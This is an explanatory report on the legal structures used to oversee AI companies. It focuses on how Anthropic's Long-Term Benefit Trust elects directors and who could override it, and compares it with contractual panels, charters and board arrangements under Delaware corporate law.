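Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a Delaware purpose trust that holds one special share in Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Its trustees use that share to choose most of the company's directors. The trust issues no rulings, whereas Meta's trust supports an outside board that rules on Meta's decisions. Because Anthropic's trust acts through the directors, it doesn't need the company to obey it, as long as it has chosen directors who take its purpose seriously.

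### How the trustees' votes reach the company

Anthropic set up the trust in 2023. According to Anthropic, the company amended its certificate of incorporation at the close of a funding round to create Class T stock, which only the trust holds. According to Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus, this stock generally lets the trust elect and remove the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board. The stock carries no right to profits and no vote on other matters put to stockholders as a whole.

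The trustees don't hold equity in the company either, and they are independent of its managers and investors, according to Anthropic (2026), which announced that Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, had been appointed as a trustee. OpenAI's nonprofit, by contrast, owns shares in the company it controls, so it gains financially when the company's value rises.

Anthropic's directors run the company. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. If most of the trustees think a new model is too dangerous to release, they can't order Anthropic to hold it back. They can advise the directors, and the four directors in the trust's seats can outvote the other three if they agree with the trustees. If those four don't agree, the trustees can remove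 them and elect others.

Replacing directors is a slow way to stop a release. The trustees would have to find willing candidates, who would then have to learn enough about the model to decide. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, the new directors would also have to weigh the stockholders' interests, and they might still release the model after seeing the same evidence as the trustees.

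*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a reading of the certificate in force shortly before Anthropic's stock market listing, found that the company had to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. The notice does not give the trustees a veto, but it gives them time to talk to their directors or replace them.

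The trust can block important decisions if the directors it elects cooperate, but few decisions at an AI company come to the trustees themselves. Some press accounts make the trust sound stronger than this. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes it as able to block important decisions.

### What the trustees must aim for, and who can sue them

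According to Morley and colleagues, who helped explain the design in 2023, the trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic "combines its pursuit of profit" with its mission of developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trustee who wanted to shut the company down for safety reasons would therefore have to explain how that served both profit and the mission.

Under the 2023 trust agreement, Anthropic could act as an enforcer, as could groups of stockholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough. These enforcers have much more reason to sue trustees who neglect the business than trustees who neglect safety. Even so, a lawsuit over the election of a cautious director would probably fail, because courts largely defer to trustees' discretion.

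### How the trust reached a majority

In 2023 the trust could elect one of five directors. That number was to rise to a majority as time passed and the company raised more money. The trust elected its first director, the software entrepreneur Jay Kreps, in 2024, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, the trust has had the right to elect four of seven directors since February 2026.

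The trust's right to elect a majority of the board does not guarantee that its appointees hold a majority at any given time. On April 14, 2026, Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan of Novartis. He filled the fourth seat, joining Kreps, Hastings and Chris Liddell. Kreps resigned in May, and loops noted that the trust had not replaced him by October 7.

For those months the board had six members, three from the trust's seats and three from the stockholders'. Under the certificate then in force, the chief executive broke ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, was a director, so if the two groups had disagreed and he had no conflict, his side would have won, even though the trust had the right to a majority. The trustees could have prevented this by appointing another director.

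### How trustees come and go

The trust has five trustee seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus in November 2026. Zinner reports that the existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote after giving notice to the board's nominating and governance committee. Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on the number of terms.

This arrangement protects independence much better than Meta's, where the company appoints the trustees and can dismiss them in certain periods. Anthropic's committee hears about a candidate in advance and can presumably object, but the trustees make the choice. The short terms could still cause trouble, because each trustee needs the others' support again within a year, and a majority can get rid of a dissenter without giving a reason.

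Anthropic's founders helped choose the original trustees. Kevin Frazier, the University of Texas law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called choosing five people for such decisions "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

Turnover has been high. Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson, two of the original five, left around the time that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, joined in January 2026, as Anthropic announced. By late October Cuéllar was no longer a trustee. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the four who were:

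- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and is the only one left from 2023
- Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who also advises the government on national security.

None of the current trustees made their name in AI safety. The original group included Paul Christiano, who is known for his work in the field and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trust's choice of directors supports this view, since they come from streaming, drugs, software and government. They may be very good at noticing that managers are hiding something, but they will depend on others to tell them whether a model is dangerous.

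### The share classes created for the listing

Anthropic adopted a new certificate of incorporation for its stock market listing in November 2026. The certificate sets out five classes of common stock, three of which exist to distribute power and carry no economic rights.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
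| F (one share) | An LLC owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters, including the other directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | The remaining 49.9 percent on general matters |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

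The founders' share is unusual because no amount of new stock can dilute it. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic equity, and Lichtenberg calculates that they could give away 98 percent without losing their say over the controlling vote. The prospectus warns buyers of Class A stock that they generally cannot affect the outcome of any stockholder vote "regardless of how they vote".

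The founders decide how to vote the Class F share only if a majority of those still in the LLC agree. Otherwise, its votes divide in the same proportion as the Class A votes. If the Class A votes split 60 to 40, for example, so do the Class F votes, and the other stockholders decide the outcome. While all seven founders remain in the LLC, any four can avoid this by agreeing.

Class F disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Until then, its voting weight stays the same no matter how few founders remain. If three remain, two of them could cast 50.1 percent of the general vote.

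Class E stock gives employees a formal part in Anthropic's governance for the first time. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that employees who go to work for a rival lose the stock. Class E ordinarily has no vote on directors. Popular AI says it concerns "specified protections", and it becomes important in the dispute over who can overrule the trust.

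### Who elects whom

The listing left the trust's four seats in place and changed who controls the other three. The table compares the board just before the listing, as loops described it, with the arrangement since.

| Seats | Before the listing | Since the listing | Once Class F ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The trust | The trust | The trust |
| 2 | Common stockholders | General vote, with a majority held by the founders' LLC | General vote, with Class A deciding |
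| 1 | Investors holding voting preferred stock | General vote, with a majority held by the founders' LLC | General vote, with Class A deciding |

Outside investors used to have their own seat, held by Yasmin Razavi. The founders can now fill all three general seats even if every other stockholder votes against them. The trust still has its majority, but the directors who might oppose it now all answer to the founders.

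If all seven directors vote with their own side, the trust's directors outvote the founders' directors four to three. The result reverses if one trust-elected director sides with the founders, and the vote ties if one of the trust's seats is empty.

Zinner reports that the trust needs additional approval for one of the four directors it chooses. If the founders or the stockholders give that approval, the trust can fill only three seats entirely as it likes, the same number as the founders, and the deciding seat goes to someone acceptable to both sides. That might be a sensible compromise, but it would give the trust less control of the board than it is usually said to have.

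### The board after the founders

KSL reports that once Class F is gone, the board will divide into three groups of similar size that serve three-year terms. With seven directors, the groups would have two, two and three members, and only one group would face election each year. Many companies once used this structure, called a staggered board, to discourage hostile takeovers, but most large US companies have since switched to electing every director each year.

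If an investor bought nearly all the Class A stock after the founders had left, and each group contained one of the three general seats, the investor could win one seat a year and would hold all three after the third election. The trust would still fill the other four, so the investor could not win control while the trust was in place. The staggered terms would delay the investor, but they would matter far more if the trust had lost its power by then.

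The new staggered terms could also slow down the trust, because stockholders by default need cause to remove directors who serve such terms. If Anthropic's certificate lets the trust remove its directors without cause, the new terms change little for the trustees. Otherwise, they might have to wait up to three years to replace a director whose judgment they no longer trust.

Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone. That reasonably describes its voting power. The main stockholder bloc able to fill the other three seats would be gone, and the public's votes would be scattered among many holders. For the first time, the trustees would choose the majority of a board that had no organized group of founders.

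### Investors with contracts instead of votes

Amazon owned 14.6 percent of Anthropic's stock after the listing and Google 13.4 percent, not counting the extra shares that the underwriters could buy. Their Class N shares give them no general vote, but Zinner points out that suppliers have other rights through contracts that set when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo.

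These contracts limit what the trust's directors can do without excessive financial harm to Anthropic. If they held back a profitable model, Anthropic might miss a revenue target and lose access to money, while about $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments fell due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. The listing eased this pressure, since the company expected to keep about $117 billion from it. Zinner adds that suppliers having such rights doesn't show that any of them has used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

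### Two places where the trust could lose its power

The trust's power rests on two documents. The certificate of incorporation states what a Class T share can do, and the trust agreement states who the trustees are, how they must use the share, and how those terms can change. Much of the confusion about who can override the trust comes from reading only one of these documents.

The trust's right to elect directors is well protected, because the trust, as the only holder of Class T stock, can veto an amendment to the certificate that would remove that right. loops found that the certificate in force before the listing also had a procedure for converting Class T stock into ordinary shares, but this required the trust's consent as well as large majorities of several other classes. Nothing else in that certificate let other stockholders override the trust.

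But someone who could rewrite the trust agreement could control how the Class T share's rights are used without amending the certificate. They could replace all the trustees, or instruct them to elect whomever the founders named. The company could also write a certificate under which the Class T rights end when an event occurs outside it, such as a vote under the trust agreement. The rights would then lapse without an amendment for the trust to veto.

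So an override may exist even though the certificate doesn't contain one. loops drew the same conclusion, and presumed that the trust agreement let some large majority of stockholders dissolve the trust. The agreement was secret at the time, but Anthropic published it less than three weeks later as an exhibit to its prospectus.

### The failsafe of 2023

The original trust agreement could change in three ways, according to Morley and colleagues:

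- The trustees and the stockholders could agree on an amendment.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A supermajority of the stockholders could make one without the trustees.

The time limit on amendments by trustees and directors makes sense because, once the trustees choose most of the directors, the two groups could otherwise expand the trust's powers without involving the stockholders.

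Morley and colleagues call the stockholders' power to act without the trustees "a kind of failsafe". It protects investors if the trustees prove incompetent or hostile to the company. They also describe the trust as a modest experiment, which is a fair reason to include such a safeguard. The supermajority required to use this power was to grow as the company gained experience with the trust and developed more powerful technology.

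There is a serious argument for such a power. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, complained to Fortune (2026) that members of the independent board of the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's could do great damage to its owner, Unilever, and "couldn't easily be removed". An AI company with no failsafe might have the same problem on a much larger scale. But the people who hold the failsafe could also use it against good trustees.

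The size of the supermajority was unclear for some time. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, records a threshold of 75 percent of the voting power until November 2025. An automated check of that entry found it only partly right, because 75 percent was one of two alternatives, and the other relied on majorities of the founders' stock and the preferred stock. The count left out Class T and non-voting preferred stock. The reported threshold after November 2025 is 85 percent.

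### Who could block a change at 85 percent

A higher threshold protects the trust because a smaller bloc of stockholders can stop a change. If a change needs 75 percent of the votes, a bloc with more than 25 percent can stop it, and if it needs 85 percent, a bloc with more than 15 percent can. The trust itself doesn't count toward the bloc, so it depends on enough other stockholders wanting to keep it.

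With the new share classes, the calculation depends on which votes count. If the 85 percent rule still applied and covered all votes on general matters, the founders' LLC, with 50.1 percent, could block any change alone. To pass a change, the founders would need another 34.9 percentage points from Class A's 49.9, or about 70 percent of the Class A votes, so opponents with slightly more than 30 percent of those votes could stop them.

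If only Class A votes counted, the founders would lose the benefit of their special share but would still be close to having a veto. They own about 240 million Class A shares each, or nearly 1.7 billion together. The 846.8 million Class N shares held by Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund are about 5 percent of the company, so the founders' shares are roughly 10 percent. Amazon, Google and the fund hold about a third of all the stock, in Class N, so the founders own about 15 percent of Class A, give or take a point or two. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities under irrevocable proxies, which Rijo found among the exhibits.

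Amazon and Google, which are among the largest outside owners of Anthropic, are excluded on either count, so they could not help abolish or preserve the trust.

### Whether founders and employees can overrule the trust

Mowshowitz read the prospectus two days after Anthropic filed it. In contrast to the earlier analyses, he concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic as long as they hold the Class F share, and that "with the employees they can overrule" the trust.

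This fits the new share classes but not the 85 percent rule as applied to general votes, under which the founders would also need most of the Class A stockholders. Anthropic created a class of stock for employees that has no economic value and votes only on a few matters, the most obvious being changes to the trust. Stokel-Walker similarly reports that changing the structure needs substantial agreement from several parties. According to KSL, the prospectus also provides for the Class T stock ceasing to exist or passing to someone not bound by Anthropic's mission, in which case the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit. A company would have little reason to plan for either outcome if nobody could bring it about.

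The most likely explanation is that the listing replaced the old supermajority of investors with a joint decision by founders and employees. The trust agreement and the new certificate set the size of the employees' vote and any waiting period, which would affect how easily the founders could get what they want. The table shows what each group can probably do.

| Who wants to weaken the trust | Can they do it? |
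|---|---|
| The directors | No, they need the stockholders and the trust to amend the certificate |
| Public stockholders | No, the founders outvote them |
| The founders | Apparently not without the employees |
| The founders and the employees | Apparently yes, even if the trustees object |
| The founders and the trustees | Probably yes, if trustees and stockholders can still amend the agreement together |

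The employees' consent is a weaker safeguard than it may appear. At OpenAI in 2023, nearly all the staff sided with the chief executive against the board and won by threatening to leave. Anthropic seems to have formalized the same alliance between staff and management in a legal procedure. Its employees work for the founders and own stock that would lose value if a model were delayed for long, and those who resign in protest and join a competitor lose their vote.

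They may also care more about safety than other companies' employees do, and many could have taken jobs elsewhere. If the founders wanted to abolish the trust to release a model that their own researchers thought dangerous, the vote might well fail. But employees would probably approve if the founders could present the trustees as outsiders who didn't understand the technology. The current trustees' backgrounds would make that easier.

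This also affects how the four-to-three majority works in practice, because trustees who know that the founders and staff can overrule them have a reason to avoid confrontations they would lose. They have the most influence in disputes that the founders do not care enough about to put to a vote, and in those where employees would side with the trust.

### Stein-Perlman's charge that the trust may be powerless

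Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who follows AI companies' safety commitments, argued in 2024 that the trust might be powerless. Anthropic had promoted it as an important safeguard but had not published the trust agreement, and outsiders could not assess the failsafe without knowing what supermajorities it required. If a few investors such as Amazon and Google owned enough stock, they might easily reach the threshold, and they would have a financial motive to do so. He also worried that the clause letting the company and certain stockholders enforce the trust might be another way to control the trustees.

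Some replies addressed parts of this. The thresholds became known, so the uncertainty was now about who owned how much voting stock. Stockholders must have held their shares for some time before they can enforce the trust, a rule that might exist to keep out corporate raiders, who could otherwise buy a stake to attack the trustees. The right to enforce a trust is also a right to make trustees do their job, which does not in itself allow anyone to take that job away from them.

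Later events addressed more of the criticism. The trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, though its directors held a working majority for only about a month before Kreps left. Amazon and Google hold stock without general voting rights, so Stein-Perlman's main fear about investors no longer applies. The trust agreement is also public.

He was right about the secrecy. For more than three years, Anthropic asked the public to rely on a safeguard that only insiders could check. On October 22, 2026, four days before Anthropic filed its prospectus, Bilanz reported that the company was courting investors while the terms of the trust were still undisclosed.

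His central question still applies, but to different people. In 2024, investors who wanted higher profits might have overruled the trust. Now the founders and their employees appear to be the ones who could. Someone who trusts the founders more than the investors will find this reassuring, and the founders did create the trust voluntarily. But the trust is supposed to be a check on the people who run Anthropic, who are the founders themselves.

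The trust has not yet had to test its power. It has elected directors and left a seat empty for months, but it has not publicly removed anyone. There is also no known case of its directors outvoting the founders over a model release.

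## Bodies created by contract or charter

A company can set up an oversight body by publishing a charter or signing a contract, without issuing stock, forming an entity or creating a trust. From outside, these bodies look alike, with well-known members, a written mandate and regular meetings. The main difference is who else signed the document, because normally only those signatories have a right to object when the company departs from it.

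| | Charter that the company issues | Contract with members or an outside organization | Contract between two companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | The company alone | The company and each member, or the company and the organization | The two companies |
| Can an outsider enforce it? | Rarely | Only if the contract gives outsiders that right | Only if the contract gives outsiders that right |
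| What a court would probably order | Nothing | Lost pay for a member; damages or an injunction for an organization | Damages, an injunction or a ruling on what the contract means |
| How it ends | The company withdraws it | It expires, one side gives notice, or both agree | It expires, or both companies agree |

### Charters that a company can withdraw

A charter that a company writes alone is a statement of policy. The company can normally revoke it, because nobody gave the company anything in return for it. The Oversight Board's charter is harder to change only because it is backed by a trust agreement.

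There is a narrow exception for people who gave something up because they relied on the policy. The official synopsis of the Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill 313* (2024) cites a 2005 case about News Corporation, in which the Court of Chancery noted that a board policy might be enforceable if stockholders had relied on it when they voted to move the company to Delaware. An AI company that won a stockholder vote by promising a safety panel could face a similar claim, but the stockholders, not the panel, would have to bring it.

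Google closed its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council after a week in 2019, which shows how easily a company can end such a body. According to Schuett and colleagues, the council had eight members and planned to meet four times a year and publish a summary of its discussions. Employees petitioned to remove two of the members, and another, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned on Twitter in protest at how Google had set the council up. The council had not given any advice that Google might have disliked, so its closure is very little evidence of whether Google would have listened to it.

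Axon's ethics board lasted three years. The company's directors appointed its first members and paid each of them $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for every board meeting they attended, or up to $15,000 a year with two official meetings. An outside group, the Policing Project, ran the meetings and drafted reports. This was a much more serious effort than Google's, but the board had no way to stop the 2022 plan for drones in schools, and members who objected could only resign. Axon put the project on hold around the time of the resignations, possibly because of the publicity.

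### Contracts with members and outside organizations

A company can sign a contract with each member of an oversight body, covering pay, confidentiality and length of term. If it dismisses a member early, a court would normally award the lost pay, which on Axon's terms would be a few thousand dollars. Courts seldom force a company to keep working with someone it has dismissed. The company could also honor every member's contract while ignoring the body's advice, and then let the contracts expire.

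A contract with an outside organization can protect the mandate itself, because the organization can sue in its own name. Schuett and colleagues suggest that the contract might let the company's directors override a decision by the same majority the reviewers reached. If seven of ten reviewers voted to block a release, 70 percent of the directors would have to vote to allow it.

They also write that the worst legal consequence the company faces for ignoring a binding decision is contractual liability. The company may owe very little, because damages compensate the party that sues for its own loss, and a nonprofit reviewer loses almost nothing when an AI company releases a model too early. The contract can set the damages in advance, but courts refuse to enforce a sum that is really a penalty.

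An injunction, a court order to do something or refrain from it, is far more useful to a reviewer than damages, but only if the court grants it in time. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, no judge can recall them. A well-drafted contract would therefore require the company to give notice some weeks before each release, and would record its agreement that money could not make up for a breach.

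Members of the public can't enforce the contract unless the parties meant to give them that right, and commercial contracts often rule it out. Enforcement therefore depends heavily on who the other party is. OpenAI's nonprofit made its agreement with a public official, California's attorney general. A small nonprofit that relies on the AI company's fees would be much less likely to sue.

The length of the contract matters just as much. If the company can end it on 90 days' notice, the body is guaranteed only 90 days of protection. A permanent contract avoids this weakness but is more likely to conflict with Delaware's rules on who runs a corporation.

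### The limit in section 141(a)

Section 141(a) of Delaware's General Corporation Law leaves the management of a corporation to its board, unless the statute or the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. The section does not mention contracts, so a company that wants to transfer its directors' decisions to an outsider may have to do so in its certificate rather than by contract.

Almost every contract limits directors to some extent. A company may promise its bank not to take on more debt, for example, and courts do not treat this as giving the bank the board's role. Delaware judges therefore ask whether a contract is an ordinary commercial bargain or a disguised rule about how the company governs itself. A contract of the second kind fails under the test from *Abercrombie v. Davies* (1956) if it substantially restricts the directors' freedom to use their own best judgment on management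 matters.

### The Moelis litigation

The leading modern case concerns Moelis & Company, an investment bank. The bank had signed an agreement with its founder, Ken Moelis, that required his prior written consent for 18 kinds of decision, including borrowing more than $20 million, adopting the annual budget, appointing or removing senior officers, paying most dividends and changing the company's name. A pension fund that owned stock in the company sued.

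In February 2024 the Court of Chancery held that most of the challenged terms were invalid. It first had to find that the agreement was an internal arrangement. According to the law firm Klehr Harrison, the factors include whether the parties have roles inside the company, whether there is a real commercial exchange, what the remedy for breach is, and whether the company can exit the agreement. Cadwalader, another firm, adds that the court contrasted the agreement with supply and credit agreements, and treated damages as typical of commercial bargains and injunctions as typical of governance rights. The court then considered the 18 consent rights together and concluded that with them in place "the Board is not really a board".

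The Delaware Supreme Court reversed this ruling on January 20, 2026, holding that the fund had sued too late (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*, 2026). According to Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026), the fund had waited nearly ten years after the signing, and the court did not decide whether the terms were valid.

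The reasoning still matters for oversight bodies. A delay in suing can bar a challenge to a voidable contract, which is valid until a court annuls it, but not to a void contract, which never had legal effect. The Supreme Court held that the Moelis terms were voidable because the company could lawfully have put all of them in its certificate of incorporation.

In *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc*, Travis Laster (2026) interprets the reversal of his own 2024 Court of Chancery ruling in *Moelis*. On his reading, a corporate act is now merely voidable if the company could have reached the same result by any lawful route, even one it did not take. The Supreme Court applied its *Moelis* reasoning again in May 2026 in *Wagner*, where the plaintiff conceded the point.

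### The 2024 amendment

Delaware's legislature added section 122(18) to the General Corporation Law without waiting for the appeal. The section took effect on August 1, 2024. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code* applies it to older contracts too, but not to lawsuits that were already pending, so *Moelis* went ahead under the old law.

The section lets a corporation make governance contracts with its current or prospective stockholders "notwithstanding" section 141(a). Under the text in the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the company can agree:

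- not to take specified actions
- to obtain the consent of "1 or more persons or bodies" before it takes them
- that it, or other persons or bodies, will act or refrain from acting in a specified way.

The company must receive something in return for the contract, and its board decides the minimum. The contract cannot override the certificate of incorporation or contain anything that Delaware law would forbid in a certificate.

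Directors keep their fiduciary duties when they sign the contract and when they decide whether to perform or breach it. According to the bill's synopsis, the section authorizes remedies only against the company, so it doesn't make directors personally liable for ignoring a consent right. A court can still set a contract aside, for example if the other party knowingly helped the directors breach their duties.

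### Promising to obey a body that owns no stock

These rules leave open a question that matters for any independent AI review panel. Suppose an AI company signs this with a nonprofit that owns none of its shares:

> The Company shall not release a Covered Model without the Panel's prior written approval.

The clause is probably valid if "Covered Model" has a narrow definition and the contract has a fixed term. But nobody appears to have tested such a clause in court, and the company can make it much safer legally.

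Section 122(18) does not protect the contract as it stands, because the Panel is neither a current nor a prospective stockholder. But the section does not require the body that gives consent to be a stockholder, so the company could sign the contract with a large investor and still make the Panel's consent a requirement. The drawback is that the investor, as the other party, would hold the right to sue. Few investors would go to court to delay a profitable model, and the investor and the company could agree to cancel the clause without asking the Panel.

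The simpler solution is to sell the Panel one share, since the section sets no minimum holding. The Panel then becomes a party in its own right. The section requires the stockholder to be contracting "in its capacity as such", so the company might later argue that a reviewer with a single token share was really selling a service. That argument looks weak if the contract describes the Panel as a stockholder and says it receives the approval right in that role.

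If the Panel holds no stock, the company has to rely on section 122(13), its general power to make contracts. According to the bill's synopsis, companies may still use that power to agree to the same types of terms with people who are not contracting as stockholders. But section 122(13) lacks the words that set section 141(a) aside, so a judge would probably still apply the factors in *Moelis*.

Some of those factors favor the Panel: it has no role inside the company, reviewing models is a service that companies pay for, and the clause covers one type of decision, while Ken Moelis's agreement covered 18. Others count against it. The clause exists to control the company, not to buy anything, and its natural remedy is an injunction. For a company whose main business is AI models, the decision to release one is also about as central to management as any.

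Even if the clause conflicted with section 141(a), it would be voidable, not void, because the certificate could contain the same rule. It would bind the company until someone successfully challenged it, and a stockholder who waited too long would lose the right to do so. The greater danger is that the company itself might raise section 141(a) as a defense the first time the Panel needs the clause and sues.

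Under section 122(5), any contract that empowers an agent to act on the company's behalf remains subject to section 141(a). The drafting should therefore give the Panel the right to withhold its approval but no authority to make the company's decisions.

A company might also ask for an escape clause like the one in the Goosehead settlement. The founders of Goosehead, an insurance business, held consent rights for as long as they owned 10 percent of the common stock. A stockholder sued after the company made the founders' 30-year-old son chief financial officer and the share price fell more than 21 percent in a day. Under the settlement, which Laster approved in June 2026, the board can act without the founders' consent if it reasonably determines that its fiduciary duties require it to. The board must normally give the founders notice and a hearing first.

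A clause like this would weaken an AI review panel, but less than it seems to. The directors would have to show that their duties required the release, not just that they thought it wise. The panel could dispute their claim in court, and the notice would give it time to ask for an injunction.

### Writing the body into the certificate

A company that wants to avoid the doubts about section 141(a) can put the approval requirement in its certificate of incorporation. After the first *Moelis* ruling, the law firm Goodwin (2024) concluded that most or all of the invalid terms would have been valid in the certificate.

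Laster now infers from the Supreme Court's decision that the certificate can require consent for quite detailed decisions, even before the board has considered them, and that no core area of the board's power is out of reach. He also thinks the certificate can narrow the directors' fiduciary duties to match. These are one judge's inferences from objections that the Supreme Court did not accept, in a case about a founder's rights. Giving such rights to a panel without stock would go only a little further, because section 141(a) lets the certificate give the board's powers to "such person or persons" as it names.

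The certificate doesn't need to contain the whole arrangement. Goodwin points out that it can refer to a separate agreement, which is easier to amend. Easier amendment is also a risk for an oversight body, so the certificate should state who must consent to changes in the agreement.

A limit in the certificate of incorporation could be easier to enforce than one in a contract. Section 124 of the General Corporation Law allows a stockholder to ask a court to stop an act that the corporation has no power to do, and allows the attorney general to sue to stop unauthorized business. If the certificate said that the company had no power to release a Covered Model without the Panel's approval, a single stockholder could arguably seek an injunction. Section 124 sets no minimum shareholding like the 2 percent threshold for suing the directors of a public benefit corporation over how they balance interests.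 Without stock, the Panel would still need a contract to be sure it could sue.

An important weakness of the certificate is that the Panel would have no say in its own removal. A contract can't be changed without the other party's consent unless its terms allow it, but Laster stresses that a certificate can always be amended and that a merger can rewrite it too. The board and stockholders could also try to defeat an existing contract with the Panel by amending the certificate to contradict it, because section 122(18) makes a contract unenforceable to the extent that it is contrary to the certificate.

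A company can close this gap by giving the Panel a special share whose holder must approve any change to the relevant provisions, including a change by merger. That would take it most of the way from a contract to an arrangement like that of Anthropic's trust. The company could instead keep the Panel's single ordinary share and promise in a section 122(18) contract not to propose amendments without the Panel's consent. Ken Moelis's agreement contained a similar consent right.

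### The Microsoft and OpenAI expert panel

When two companies create a body by contract, neither can abolish it alone. This protection can be strong if the companies want opposite things from the body.

Microsoft and OpenAI announced a panel like this in October 2025. Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology were to last until AGI arrived, so OpenAI had a financial reason to declare that it had built AGI, and Microsoft had a reason to deny it. OpenAI said that under the new terms, an independent expert panel would verify any such declaration. If OpenAI had declared AGI without going through the panel, Microsoft could have asked a court to rule that its rights continued. Outsiders probably could not have sued, though much of the public might have cared whether OpenAI had built AGI.

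The panel's task was to decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI, not whether the technology was safe to release, so it was closer to an appraiser in a business dispute than to a safety body.

It also seems to have lost that task within about six months. In February 2026 the companies said the definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). On April 27 they amended the deal. Microsoft's license to models and products became non-exclusive and now runs through 2032. According to OpenAI (2026), its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

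That announcement did not mention AGI or the panel. iClarified's *Microsoft and OpenAI Revise Partnership, Remove AGI Clause and Exclusivity* (2026) reports that the amendment removed the AGI clause, which would leave the panel with nothing to verify. The panel may still have a role in determining how long Microsoft has access to OpenAI's confidential research methods. Under the October terms, that access was to end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first, and the April announcement did not address it.

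As far as the published terms show, the panel's members had no say in this. Their position was secure until Microsoft and OpenAI settled their disagreement about money, after which neither company had a reason to keep the panel. An AI company that wants a lasting oversight body should look for a contract partner that will still have a reason to keep it after the next round of negotiations.

### Ben & Jerry's independent board

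Ben & Jerry's had much longer experience with this form. When Unilever, a consumer goods group, bought it in 2000, the merger agreement provided for independent directors to protect the brand's social mission. These directors chose their own successors and could override Unilever on matters within that mission. According to Gioino, the two sides kept their disagreements private for about two decades.

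In 2021 the independent board announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the license of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several US states sold a total of almost $1 billion in Unilever holdings from their pension funds. Unilever's stock fell 8 percent in the first week and by more than a fifth over six months. The dispute may not explain all of the longer fall, since many other things affect the value of a company that size.

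In 2022, Unilever overrode Ben & Jerry's independent board by giving the Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which the directors had tried to prevent. The board sued in a federal court in New York. The judge refused to block the deal while the case continued, because the board had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm, and the two sides settled that December. In November 2024, the board sued again, accusing Unilever of silencing its statements about Gaza.

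The court's refusal to issue an emergency order shows that an approval right is weaker in practice than on paper. The board had a contract and was willing to enforce it, but Unilever could sign the deal first and defend it afterward. If an AI company ignored its review panel's right of approval, the panel would also have to go to court quickly. It might have a better case for an emergency order, because the harm from a dangerous model is easier to call irreparable than the harm in the Unilever case.

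Unilever later dismissed Ben & Jerry's chief executive, David Stever. Ben & Jerry's said Unilever did this because he had supported the brand's political activism. Co-founder Jerry Greenfield quit during the dispute, and Unilever then spun off its ice cream businesses. The independent board could no longer harm Unilever, so it lost whatever influence that threat had given it. A contract that creates an oversight body therefore needs to cover what happens when the company changes hands.

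Jesse Fried thinks that OpenAI's board damaged its own cause in 2023. In a paper with Idan Reiter, he argues that Ben & Jerry's also shows that directors who guard a mission can hurt investors and still achieve the opposite of what they wanted. The facts better support the claim that such directors can defeat their own aims than Fried's complaint that the Ben & Jerry's directors could do whatever they liked. They could announce a decision and cause Unilever a great deal of trouble, but Unilever owned the business and reversed the decision within about a year.

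## One oversight body in four legal forms: how each can be ended or bypassed

Alder is an invented AI company, a public benefit corporation (PBC) in Delaware with 11 directors. It has issued 100 million ordinary shares with one vote each, and its certificate of incorporation lets the board issue 30 million more. The founder is the chief executive and owns 21 million shares. Alder also has an oversight body of five members, any three of whom can block the release of a powerful model. The body could take four forms:

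- As a board committee, it consists of five of the 11 directors, and a board resolution gives it the board's power over releases.
- As a nonprofit, it is a Delaware charity whose five directors choose their own successors. It holds Alder's only Class S share, and the certificate forbids Alder to release a powerful model if the holder of that share objects.
- As a purpose trust, it has five trustees who hold the same Class S share and choose their own successors. Alder is the settlor but cannot dismiss anyone, and an independent enforcer can sue the trustees.
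- As a contractual panel, it consists of five experts with a five-year contract. Each owns one ordinary share, which brings the contract under section 122(18).

Delaware's default rules cover everything else.

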